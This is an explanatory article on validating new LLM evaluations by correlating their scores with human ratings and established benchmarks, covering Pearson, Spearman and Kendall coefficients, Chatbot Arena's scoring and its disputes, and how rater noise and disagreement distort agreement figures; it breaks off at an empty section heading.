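# Validating New LLM Evaluations by Correlation with Human Judgement and Established Benchmarks

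## Why new evaluations are checked by correlation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. People who build, buy or regulate such models compare them by their scores, and the scores come from evaluation methods of a few kinds. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers. An automatic metric is a formula that turns a piece of text into a number, usually by comparing it with a text that a person wrote. An LLM judge is itself a language model, prompted to grade another model's answer or to pick the better of two. (The kinds overlap: plenty of benchmarks use an LLM judge as their scoring rule.)

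When a task has one right answer, scoring is easy because a program can compare the model's answer with the answer key. This is still the most common method. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings.

A request to summarise a report or draft a letter has too many good answers to list in advance. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that a metric that counts shared words will give a low score to a correct paraphrase. Human readers can recognise a correct paraphrase, and their ratings remain the accepted standard. But collecting those ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers keep building cheaper methods as substitutes.

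The cheaper method must then be checked, but there is no list of the models' true quality to check it against. Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key has this problem, because the key shows whether each answer is right but not whether many right answers amount to "reasoning". Researchers therefore see whether the new scores agree with other measurements of the same models, such as human ratings or scores on an older benchmark. The older measurement is called the *reference*, and evaluating an evaluation method is usually called *meta-evaluation*.

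### One number for a set of models

In the usual meta-evaluation, researchers score a set of $n$ models with the new method and look up or collect a reference score for each model. They then summarize the relation between the two sets of scores with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed order. They report this number, often in a single sentence.

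Three coefficients are in common use. Write $x_i$ for the reference score of model $i$, $y_i$ for its score on the new method, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two averages. Pearson's $r$ works on the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ discards the scores and keeps the ranks. It is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, and if no two models tie it reduces to

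$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through the models pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) favours $\rho$ and $\tau$ for checks against expert judgement because expert ratings are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good.

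Here is a small made-up case with five models.

| Model | Reference score | New score | Reference rank | New rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 52 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The five models form ten pairs, of which nine are concordant and one (B and C) is discordant, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Pearson's formula gives $840/\sqrt{1000 \times 807.2}$, or about 0.93.

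The same data, with the same single swap, give an $r$ of 0.93, a $\rho$ of 0.9 and a $\tau$ of 0.8, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 in one paper is not a worse result than a $\rho$ of 0.9 in another. Subtracting 30 points from every new score, or halving them all, changes none of the three coefficients. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can construct efficient benchmarks, makes the same point about rankings: "a benchmark can preserve the ordering while shifting or compressing all scores".

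*EvalBuilder* also uses pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the two methods put in the same order. In the example it is 9 out of 10. Without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, which makes $\tau$ easier to interpret. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) studies how models perform across European languages. Its ranking of five models has a $\tau$ of 0.60 with LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes), 0.40 with the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the expert-written exam HLE, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. If there were no ties, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the ten pairs, respectively, are in the same order. One flipped pair changes $\tau$ by 0.2, so the paper's description of the values as "descriptive rather than significant" seems right.

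Ties are common in practice, since many scores are counts or pass/fail marks, and a variant named $\tau_b$ corrects for them:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ the number that tie on one method and $n_2$ the number that tie on the other. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies $\tau_b$ to individual tasks, not whole models. One human annotator and three LLM judges rated the same 50 tasks on three measures, giving nine coefficients between 0.32 and 0.67. The paper concludes that the judges "produce task-level rankings that align with human assessments". That is generous at the lower end of the range, since in data without ties, 0.32 would mean that judge and annotator ordered 66% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

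### Same ability, cheap substitute, or something new

Authors use a coefficient to support one of three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

One claim is that the new method measures the same ability as the reference. For example, if a new reasoning benchmark ranks models much as an established one does, the argument is that it measures reasoning too.

Another claim is that the new method can replace the reference at lower cost. This claim assumes less about what the scores mean. A user who wants to know how people would rank a new model only needs an LLM judge to put the models in the same order, whether or not it "measures preference". But the claim is also broader, because the substitute has to work on models that were not in the validation. *EvalBuilder* therefore counts pairs of models that were visible during the benchmark's construction separately from pairs with at least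 one held-out model.

Researchers can also use a low correlation to argue that a new method measures something the reference misses. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, had ten models set each other questions and awarded points for answering well and for finding another model's weak spots. The ranking had a $\rho$ of only 0.314 with MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), over six shared models, and 0.406 with Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues say their method shows "differences that answer-only and human-preference evaluations can miss".

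That may well be so, but the low coefficient does not show it. Random scores would also correlate poorly with MMLU-Pro. Six models are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, a $\rho$ of 0.314 is compatible with a true value near 0.9 and with one well below zero. *LivingArena* contains better evidence. Chen and colleagues split their games into two halves and compared the errors each model made in each subject area. The two halves correlated at $r = 0.812$, so the games measure something fairly consistently. Weak spots also reappeared on new questions from a different questioner. A model failed 18.3% of the time in an area where it had failed before, compared with 3.6% in areas where it had not.

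Psychologists have had terms for these distinctions for decades. *Reliability* is how closely a measurement agrees with a repetition of itself, and the split-half comparison in *LivingArena* is a standard test of it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it names. Campbell and Fiske (1959) described two kinds of evidence for it, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. *Convergent validity* means that scores from a new instrument correlate strongly with scores from an already validated instrument for the same or a similar concept. *Discriminant validity* means that the new instrument's scores correlate less strongly with scores from instruments for dissimilar concepts.

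A single correlation with a single reference can supply only convergent evidence. If a new test of medical reasoning correlates at 0.9 with an older medical test and also at 0.9 with a trivia quiz, the first correlation is little evidence that the new test measures medical reasoning in particular. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. They add that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through this kind of validation, so the "already validated instrument" in the definition is usually missing.

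These claims call for roughly three different kinds of evidence. The claim that a new evaluation measures the same ability as an existing measure requires both convergent and discriminant evidence. The claim that it can substitute for the existing measure requires agreement that holds on new models and in the decisions the substitute will be used for. The claim that it measures something new first requires high reliability, since noise would otherwise explain the disagreement, and then some independent evidence that the new thing is worth measuring.

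### From BLEU to Chatbot Arena

Validating by correlation is older than LLMs, and much of the practice comes from machine translation. BLEU, a metric from 2002, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations. It caps the credit for repeated words, takes a geometric mean over sequences of different lengths, and penalises output that is too short. The paper that introduced BLEU supported it with Pearson's $r$ between its scores and human judgements of a handful of Chinese-to-English translation systems. This correlation was system-level, meaning each point was the average score of a whole system.

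ROUGE did the same for summaries in 2004, with all three coefficients and three years of data from a summarisation competition. BERTScore (2020) compared numerical vectors from a neural network instead of counting shared words, and its developers checked it on single segments of text as well as on whole systems. LLM judges came next. Oliva and colleagues review how each of these metrics first gained its reputation. Nearly all the original papers report good correlations, but their tasks, datasets, coefficients and levels of comparison differ, and the reviewers call the correlations "not directly comparable".

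A coefficient from one setting also did not carry over to another. Oliva and colleagues describe conflicting findings on ROUGE-1, the most popular variant, which counts single shared words. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found it the weakest variant on a set of news summaries, while Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found it the best on different data. Liu and Liu (2008) had already reported low correlations between ROUGE and human ratings for summaries of meetings. These findings don't contradict the 2004 validation, which covered only particular systems and texts, but later users treated its result as a property of the metric.

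In 2023 and 2024, developers of LLM benchmarks increasingly took their human reference from Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to the site vote between two answers before learning which models wrote them. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the site's ranking, and the developers of Arena-Hard used the same reference. In 2024, a developer could validate a benchmark in an afternoon with a column copied from a public leaderboard, whereas the BLEU team had needed people to judge translations.

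### What authors conclude from their coefficients

Three benchmarks from 2025 show how authors argue from such numbers. The models they evaluate are out of date as of late 2026, but the reasoning is still typical.

In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted test questions that could not have been in any model's training data. Their ArxivRollBench generates questions from newly posted research papers in three formats: reorder shuffled sentences, fill in missing sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. To check whether the results reflect real ability, they correlated results on each format with Chatbot Arena. They report a Spearman correlation of "up to" 0.70 in the text, but their table lists 0.76 for ordering, 0.61 for gap-filling and 0.73 for choosing the next passage. The corresponding values of Pearson's $r$ are 0.71, 0.51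 and 0.69. They conclude that the benchmarks "effectively capture the realistic capabilities of LLMs".

That is a lot to conclude from these numbers. For gap-filling, $r^2$, the share of variance that the two sets of scores have in common, is about a quarter. It is also unclear why putting sentences in order should take the same ability as writing answers that visitors to a website like. The figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that better models tend to do better at nearly everything. The three formats correlate with one another at 0.86, more than any of them does with Chatbot Arena, but they share source articles and a multiple-choice style, so some of that agreement may reflect the method rather than the models' abilities. The evidence on reliability is stronger. Liang and colleagues generated the computer-science questions 32 times from the same articles and tested one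 model on every version, and the standard deviation of its scores was below one point.

Park, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUEBench*, built a benchmark of 1,329 office-style requests in 12 languages. Each request has a checklist, an LLM judge goes through it, and an answer that misses a single item fails. Over 24 or 31 models, depending on the reference, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with Chatbot Arena, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and 0.93 with MMLU-Pro. Park and colleagues make all three kinds of claim in one paper:

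- *Same ability.* They describe the three correlations as "indicating its reliability as a general-purpose LLM performance metric".
- *Substitute.* Three people judged 150 answers, and the checklist judge agreed with them better than three rival scoring schemes did. Park and colleagues call their protocol an "effective and reliable substitute for resource-intensive human evaluations", though they also say of the agreement that "it remains low in absolute terms".
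- *Something new.* The model Phi-4 came 13th on MMLU-Pro and 8th on GPQA Diamond but 24th on TRUEBench. Park and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the field needs evaluations that "better reflect real-world usage scenarios and constraints".

The case for TRUEBench is that academic tests miss what matters in office work, yet its ranking is closer to those of two academic tests than to the votes of ordinary users. These points are in tension, though both can be true. When Park and colleagues gave partial credit for each checklist item, all three correlations fell (the one with Chatbot Arena from 0.74 to 0.63). They count this in favour of strict scoring, but that only follows if the goal is to agree with the older rankings.

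Agreement with *other* benchmarks is convergent evidence. Reliability, in the psychologists' sense, requires repeating the same measurement, but the word is widely used more loosely, so a reader who sees "reliable" in a benchmark paper should check what the authors actually repeated.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs* (LOL), use the word in the same loose way. Eight models take turns setting questions, answering them and marking each other's answers, with no fixed test. The league's mathematics ranking had a $\rho$ of 0.74 with the competition-problem benchmark MATH500 and 0.71 with both AIME2024 and the mathematics category of Chatbot Arena. For its programming ranking, $\rho$ was 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. Guo and colleagues interpret the agreement as "supporting the reliability of LOL's rankings" and the remaining disagreement as a sign that the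 league offers "a complementary perspective".

It is hard to see which coefficient would have counted against the league, since 0.95 could have been read as reliability and 0.5 as a highly complementary perspective. An easy remedy is to state beforehand which claim the coefficient has to support and what value would refute it. Guo and colleagues do have evidence of reliability in the strict sense, from five independent runs of each contest, and they present their scheme as an addition to existing evaluations, not a replacement.

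### How often anyone checks

These three papers at least ran the comparison. The review by Bean and colleagues indicates how many papers do. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, up to 2024, and filtered them by keyword, automatic screening and manual review to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded the articles using a common questionnaire.

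About half, 53.4%, offered some evidence of construct validity, and the bar was not high: it was enough for authors to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. A comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena appeared in 35.2%, and a comparison with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (The percentages are themselves somewhat noisy. Where two reviewers coded the same article, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.)

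The 16.0% refers to comparisons of results on the benchmark, such as whether model A really beat model B, and doesn't include tests on the correlation coefficient between two evaluations. A coefficient calculated from eight or thirty models is also an estimate, and its margin of error can be wide. Guo and colleagues report p-values for their coefficients, while the correlation tables for ArxivRollBench and TRUEBench list only the coefficients.

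## Choosing a human reference and measuring its error

Error in a correlation coefficient can come from the human reference as well as from a small set of models. People misread answers, vote carelessly and disagree with one another, and this random error lowers the coefficient. A bias that the raters share with the new method, such as a preference for long answers, can raise it.

### Crowds, experts and colleagues

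Most human references are crowd votes, expert ratings or a small set of ratings that the benchmark's own developers made or commissioned.

Crowd votes are plentiful and cover questions that people actually ask, but nobody checks whether voters verified the facts. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Chatbot Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human data labelling, so it has an interest in finding that untrained voters do badly. The disagreement rate is also surprisingly high. If ties are ignored, coin flips would produce about 50% disagreement, yet random votes could not separate strong models from weak ones as the site does. The sample may have contained many close calls.

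Expert ratings cost more, and experts do not always agree. In SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports their agreement as a Krippendorff's α of 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Experts can also be swayed by surface polish. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

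In-house annotation is quick, and the raters know the criteria well, but there are usually few of them and they may share the developers' assumptions.

The best human reference depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark for predicting what users will like needs users' votes, despite their faults. A benchmark of medical accuracy needs doctors' judgements, and a high correlation with crowd votes would be weak evidence that it measures accuracy.

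### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves for ranking players in sports and games. Each model $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

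With $\pi_i = e^{\beta_i}$, this becomes a logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros for all the others. Fitting finds the values of $\beta$ that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all pairings together, so two models can be scored on the same scale even if no vote compared them directly. Some benchmarks instead compare every model with one fixed opponent.

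The site then rescales $\beta$ to resemble chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%.

These small percentages matter to anyone who turns the scores into ranks. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the site's rankings, showed Alibaba's qwen3.8-max entering the overall list in 5th place on 3 August 2026, with 1496 points, 13 behind the leader. By 7 September it had fallen to 22nd place, with 1480 points, 27 behind the leader. Over those five weeks, the leader's expected share of wins against it rose only from 52% to 54%.

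The Bradley–Terry model also needs an unbiased sample of votes and a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. It assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. That is reasonable when models are always compared on the same task, but visitors to the site ask about different things from one year to the next.

### What style control changes

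In August 2024, the site's operators tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style terms to the regression:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(X^\top\beta + Z^\top\gamma)$$

Here $X$ is the row of 1, −1 and zeros, $\operatorname{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $Z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values before normalisation, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. The coefficients $\gamma$ capture the effect of style, so the model scores $\beta$ measure strength with style held equal.

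Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One extra normalised unit of length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28, compared with about 1.03 for lists.

The ranking changed considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On the harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. A developer validating a benchmark that month could therefore have chosen between two quite different human references from the same site. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

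Style-controlled scores are not automatically the better reference, however. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that length can go together with quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of that benefit to length. If a benchmark's judge is supposed to ignore length, its developers should correlate its results with the scores both with and without style control. A much higher correlation with the uncontrolled scores would suggest that the judge rewards the same padding as the voters do.

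### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

The most detailed criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), which examined about 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and complained to the operators about how rarely those models appeared. The operators replied publicly, and the two sides disagree about both the facts and their interpretation.

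**Private testing.** Some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site at once and published the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. If each variant's score contains random error, the highest of $N$ scores is too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

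Nobody disputes that the inequality exists, but estimates of its size differ. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena (the site's current name) puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on a variance that Singh and colleagues chose.

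The objection is sound, but it applies to the operators' figure too. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 lies about 2.2 above. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, while a gain of 11 from 50 requires about 5. The operators simulated *identical* submissions, whose scores differ only through voting noise. Real variants also differ in substance, so part of the gain is genuine, because the company has found the variant that voters like best. Arena defends this as what a benchmark is meant to do. Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, objected that the operators' first response did not address the central issue, that picking the best of dozens of hidden scores encourages companies to game the ranking.

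**Identical models with different scores.** Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The two scores are therefore consistent with each other, but noise alone still put them several ranks apart. Anyone who computes Spearman's ρ from the ranks and ignores the intervals will count that noise as a real difference.

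**Removed models.** The site stopped or nearly stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model's score still reflects the older mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through reordered the whole ranking. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

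**Access to data.** Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the site. On Arena-Hard, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

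Arena rejected this as evidence about its own ranking because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge instead of human voters. But Arena-Hard is trusted because its ranking has 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's. Arena's operators were in effect refusing to accept a benchmark with a near-perfect correlation as a substitute for human votes, at least for models trained on data from the site. They may well be right, and the same caution applies to other benchmarks validated this way.

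Arena says that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants, subject to capacity. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

The most serious problem for validation may be that, as Singh and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that the version of a model on the leaderboard is the one the public can use. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a variant of Llama 4 Maverick specifically to do well on the site. If a benchmark developer tests the public version but uses the tuned version's leaderboard score, the correlation pairs scores from two different models.

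### The site in late 2026

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and is now a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported in June that the site's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Developers used to treat the site as a disinterested public resource. Its owners now have a commercial stake in evaluation, though this doesn't show that the scores are biased.

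The site has separate rankings for front-end programming, images, video and agents, and IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores between them. The top scores in the overall ranking are very close. On 7 September 2026, the first two models had 1507 and 1505 points, with intervals of ±5 and ±4, and the top ten were within about 15 points of each other.

It is still the largest source of human comparisons between current models, and it has no obvious replacement for claims about what users prefer. A paper that uses it should at least give the date of the scores, the ranking and category, whether style control was on, the exact model versions, and the intervals. It is also safer to leave out retired models, or to report the coefficient with and without them.

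### How noise caps the coefficient

Even if a new benchmark measured exactly what human raters care about, its correlation with their ratings would be less than 1, because the ratings contain error. In 1904, Charles Spearman worked out how much this kind of error lowers a correlation.

Write each observed score as a true score plus an error, $X = T_X + E_X$ for the reference and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$ for the new method. The reliability of the reference is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models:

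$$R_X = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

and likewise for $R_Y$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the variances but not to the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two inflated standard deviations gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

If the two reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the square root of their product is $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85. This is the highest observed correlation that can be expected, even if the true correlation is 1. An observed correlation of 0.80 would therefore give an estimated true correlation of $0.80/0.85$, or about 0.94.

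The formula holds for Pearson's $r$ but only approximately for rank correlations. Dividing by the cap also raises the coefficient more when the data are noisier, and a poor estimate of reliability can push the "corrected" value above 1. Authors should therefore report both the corrected and observed coefficients.

The usual way to estimate the reliability of human ratings is to split the raters:

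1. Divide the raters at random into two halves.
2. Compute every model's average score separately in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across models. Call the result $r_h$.
4. Each half has only half the raters, so $r_h$ understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this: $R = 2r_h/(1+r_h)$.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

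If two halves of the human ratings correlate at 0.67, the full set has a reliability of about 0.80. For pairwise votes, one fits a Bradley–Terry model to each half. It's better to split by person than by vote, because otherwise the same person's habits end up in both halves and look like agreement. If both halves rated the same prompts, the estimate leaves out error from the choice of prompts.

Someone who has only published scores can make a rough estimate of reliability from the confidence intervals, by dividing the average squared standard error by the variance of the scores and subtracting the result from 1. If ten models are spread evenly between 1492 and 1507 points, much like Arena's top ten in September 2026, and each has an interval of ±5, the standard error is about 2.6 and the reliability is about 0.74. The expected correlation with these scores is then no more than 0.86, even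 for a noise-free benchmark. If the same ten models were spread over 300 points, the reliability would be above 0.99. Voting noise therefore matters a great deal among close competitors but hardly at all when the models differ widely in quality.

### When a judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other

Papers on LLM judges often compare the judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another. Higher agreement for the judge does not necessarily mean that it is at least as good as a person.

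Often, a judge can beat the human–human figure by a wide margin simply because the judge is compared with an average of several raters, while the human figure compares individuals. Suppose two individual raters correlate at 0.49, entirely because of the quality they are both trying to rate. By the formula above, a noise-free judge of that quality would correlate at $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$ with either of them. If the judge is instead compared with the average of five such raters, whose errors partly cancel, the cap rises to about 0.91. The fair comparison is between the judge and one more person, with both measured against an average that excludes that person's ratings.

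A coefficient above the *cap* may be luck in a small sample. Otherwise it suggests that the errors are not independent, for example because the judge and the raters both favour long answers, or because someone adjusted the judge's prompt on the same ratings.

Averages over all items can hide a further problem. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that five people had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label about 10,000 pairs, 20 times each, and then sorted the pairs by how much the people had agreed.

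| Pairs | Share of the set | Human–human α | Human majority–model majority α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match the human majority as well as people match each other. It does worse than people on the clear cases and appears to do far better on the disputed ones. But Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can look good on disputed items, because when two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, any third answer must match one of them.

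Comparing the model with the human figure of 1.00 is somewhat unfair, because the pairs were selected for unanimous human agreement. A sixth person would not have scored 1.00 either. The more useful figure is the 11% of cases in which the model's majority label differed from a unanimous human label. These are probably real mistakes, and the overall score of 0.72 did not reveal them.

A single coefficient can also hide the fact that a judge avoids the ends of the scale. On the coherence ratings in SummEval, Mistral Large had an α of 0.49 with the human median. It never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the human median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Plotting the judge's ratings separately for each human rating shows this pattern.

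### Disagreement that is not error

The attenuation formula treats every disagreement between raters as noise around one true score, but many tasks have no such score. For example, a careful rater may see both a toxic and a harmless reading of a sarcastic comment.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *forced choice*, in which raters must pick one option, from a *response set*, in which they mark every option that could reasonably apply. Validation studies nearly always use forced choice and take the majority answer as correct.

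Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 70 call it harmless. The 30 may think it is clearly toxic and the 70 that it clearly isn't, or all 100 may think both answers are defensible and 30 happened to choose "toxic". A website that removes whatever most raters could reasonably read as toxic would keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second, yet the forced-choice data are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be worked out from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several options fit.

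This matters more because judges resolve such cases differently from one another, so they can't all match people. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimate ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the judge.

They then compared eight commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, standard validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Validation against response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's keep-or-remove decisions.

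That reversal is striking, but the conditions favoured it. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the human response sets from an assumed parameter, which they varied over the range they had seen in the LLM judges. For the toxicity task, they also selected comments with low rater agreement. The 30% therefore shows how badly standard validation can mislead, but it isn't an estimate of the typical error. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, the same judge came out best on both a standard agreement measure and a practical one.

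Their main remedy takes little effort. It is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark all acceptable options. For an existing dataset, one can collect both forced choices and answers that mark every acceptable option on a sample of 100 or 200 ratings, then use the sample to estimate how people choose when forced. Failing that, comparing the whole distribution of human answers with the judge's distribution generally works better than comparing majorities.

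### One annotator and fifty tasks

None of these checks is possible when the reference ratings come from a single person. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, which uses LLM judges to grade tests for customer-service agents, is a recent case. Its nine τ values all rely on one annotator, who rated all 50 tasks and was one of the paper's authors. The paper nevertheless refers to "independent human annotations".

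With only one annotator, we can't compare ratings between groups of annotators, so the reliability of the human ratings is unknown. The lowest coefficient, 0.32, could reflect a poor judge or an inconsistent annotator. The higher coefficients are ambiguous too, because the annotator followed the same criteria as the judges' prompts, and an outsider might have read those criteria differently. All nine coefficients are statistically significant, but that only rules out a true value of zero.

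The 50 tasks came from benchmarks written by five models, ranging from GPT-5.4 to the small Llama-3.2-1B, so some of the agreement may reflect that the judges and the annotator could both tell good generators from bad ones. Agreement was highest on the most concrete question, how many policy rules a task breaks (0.55 to 0.67), and lower on whether the expected behaviour fits the task or the policy (0.32 to 0.55).

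The choice of human reference can change which LLM judge ranks first. Elangovan and colleagues compared judges on the SummEval summaries whose relevance the experts disagreed about most. Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation with the median rating, at 0.42. When the reference was one expert's ratings, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first at 0.22, and Mistral Large had 0.19.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* has better evidence from a test that needs no annotator. The test swapped the expected behaviours between tasks in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a benchmark, and the judge's consistency score fell steadily as the share of swapped tasks increased. This shows that the judge detects gross mismatches. The human ratings are needed to test whether it also grades subtler mismatches as people would, and they would be much easier to interpret if a second annotator from outside the team had worked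 through the same 50 tasks.

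## Choosing reference benchmarks and interpreting agreement with them

Many new benchmarks have little to do with human preference. Developers of arithmetic or bug-fixing tests usually compare them with older benchmarks that are scored automatically, because the results are public and cover many models. This avoids the noise of human voting, but several older benchmarks may seem equally suitable and give quite different correlation coefficients. Most benchmarks also correlate with one another to some extent whatever they test, so even a high coefficient may not show that two benchmarks measure the same ability.

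### How far the coefficient depends on the developer's choices

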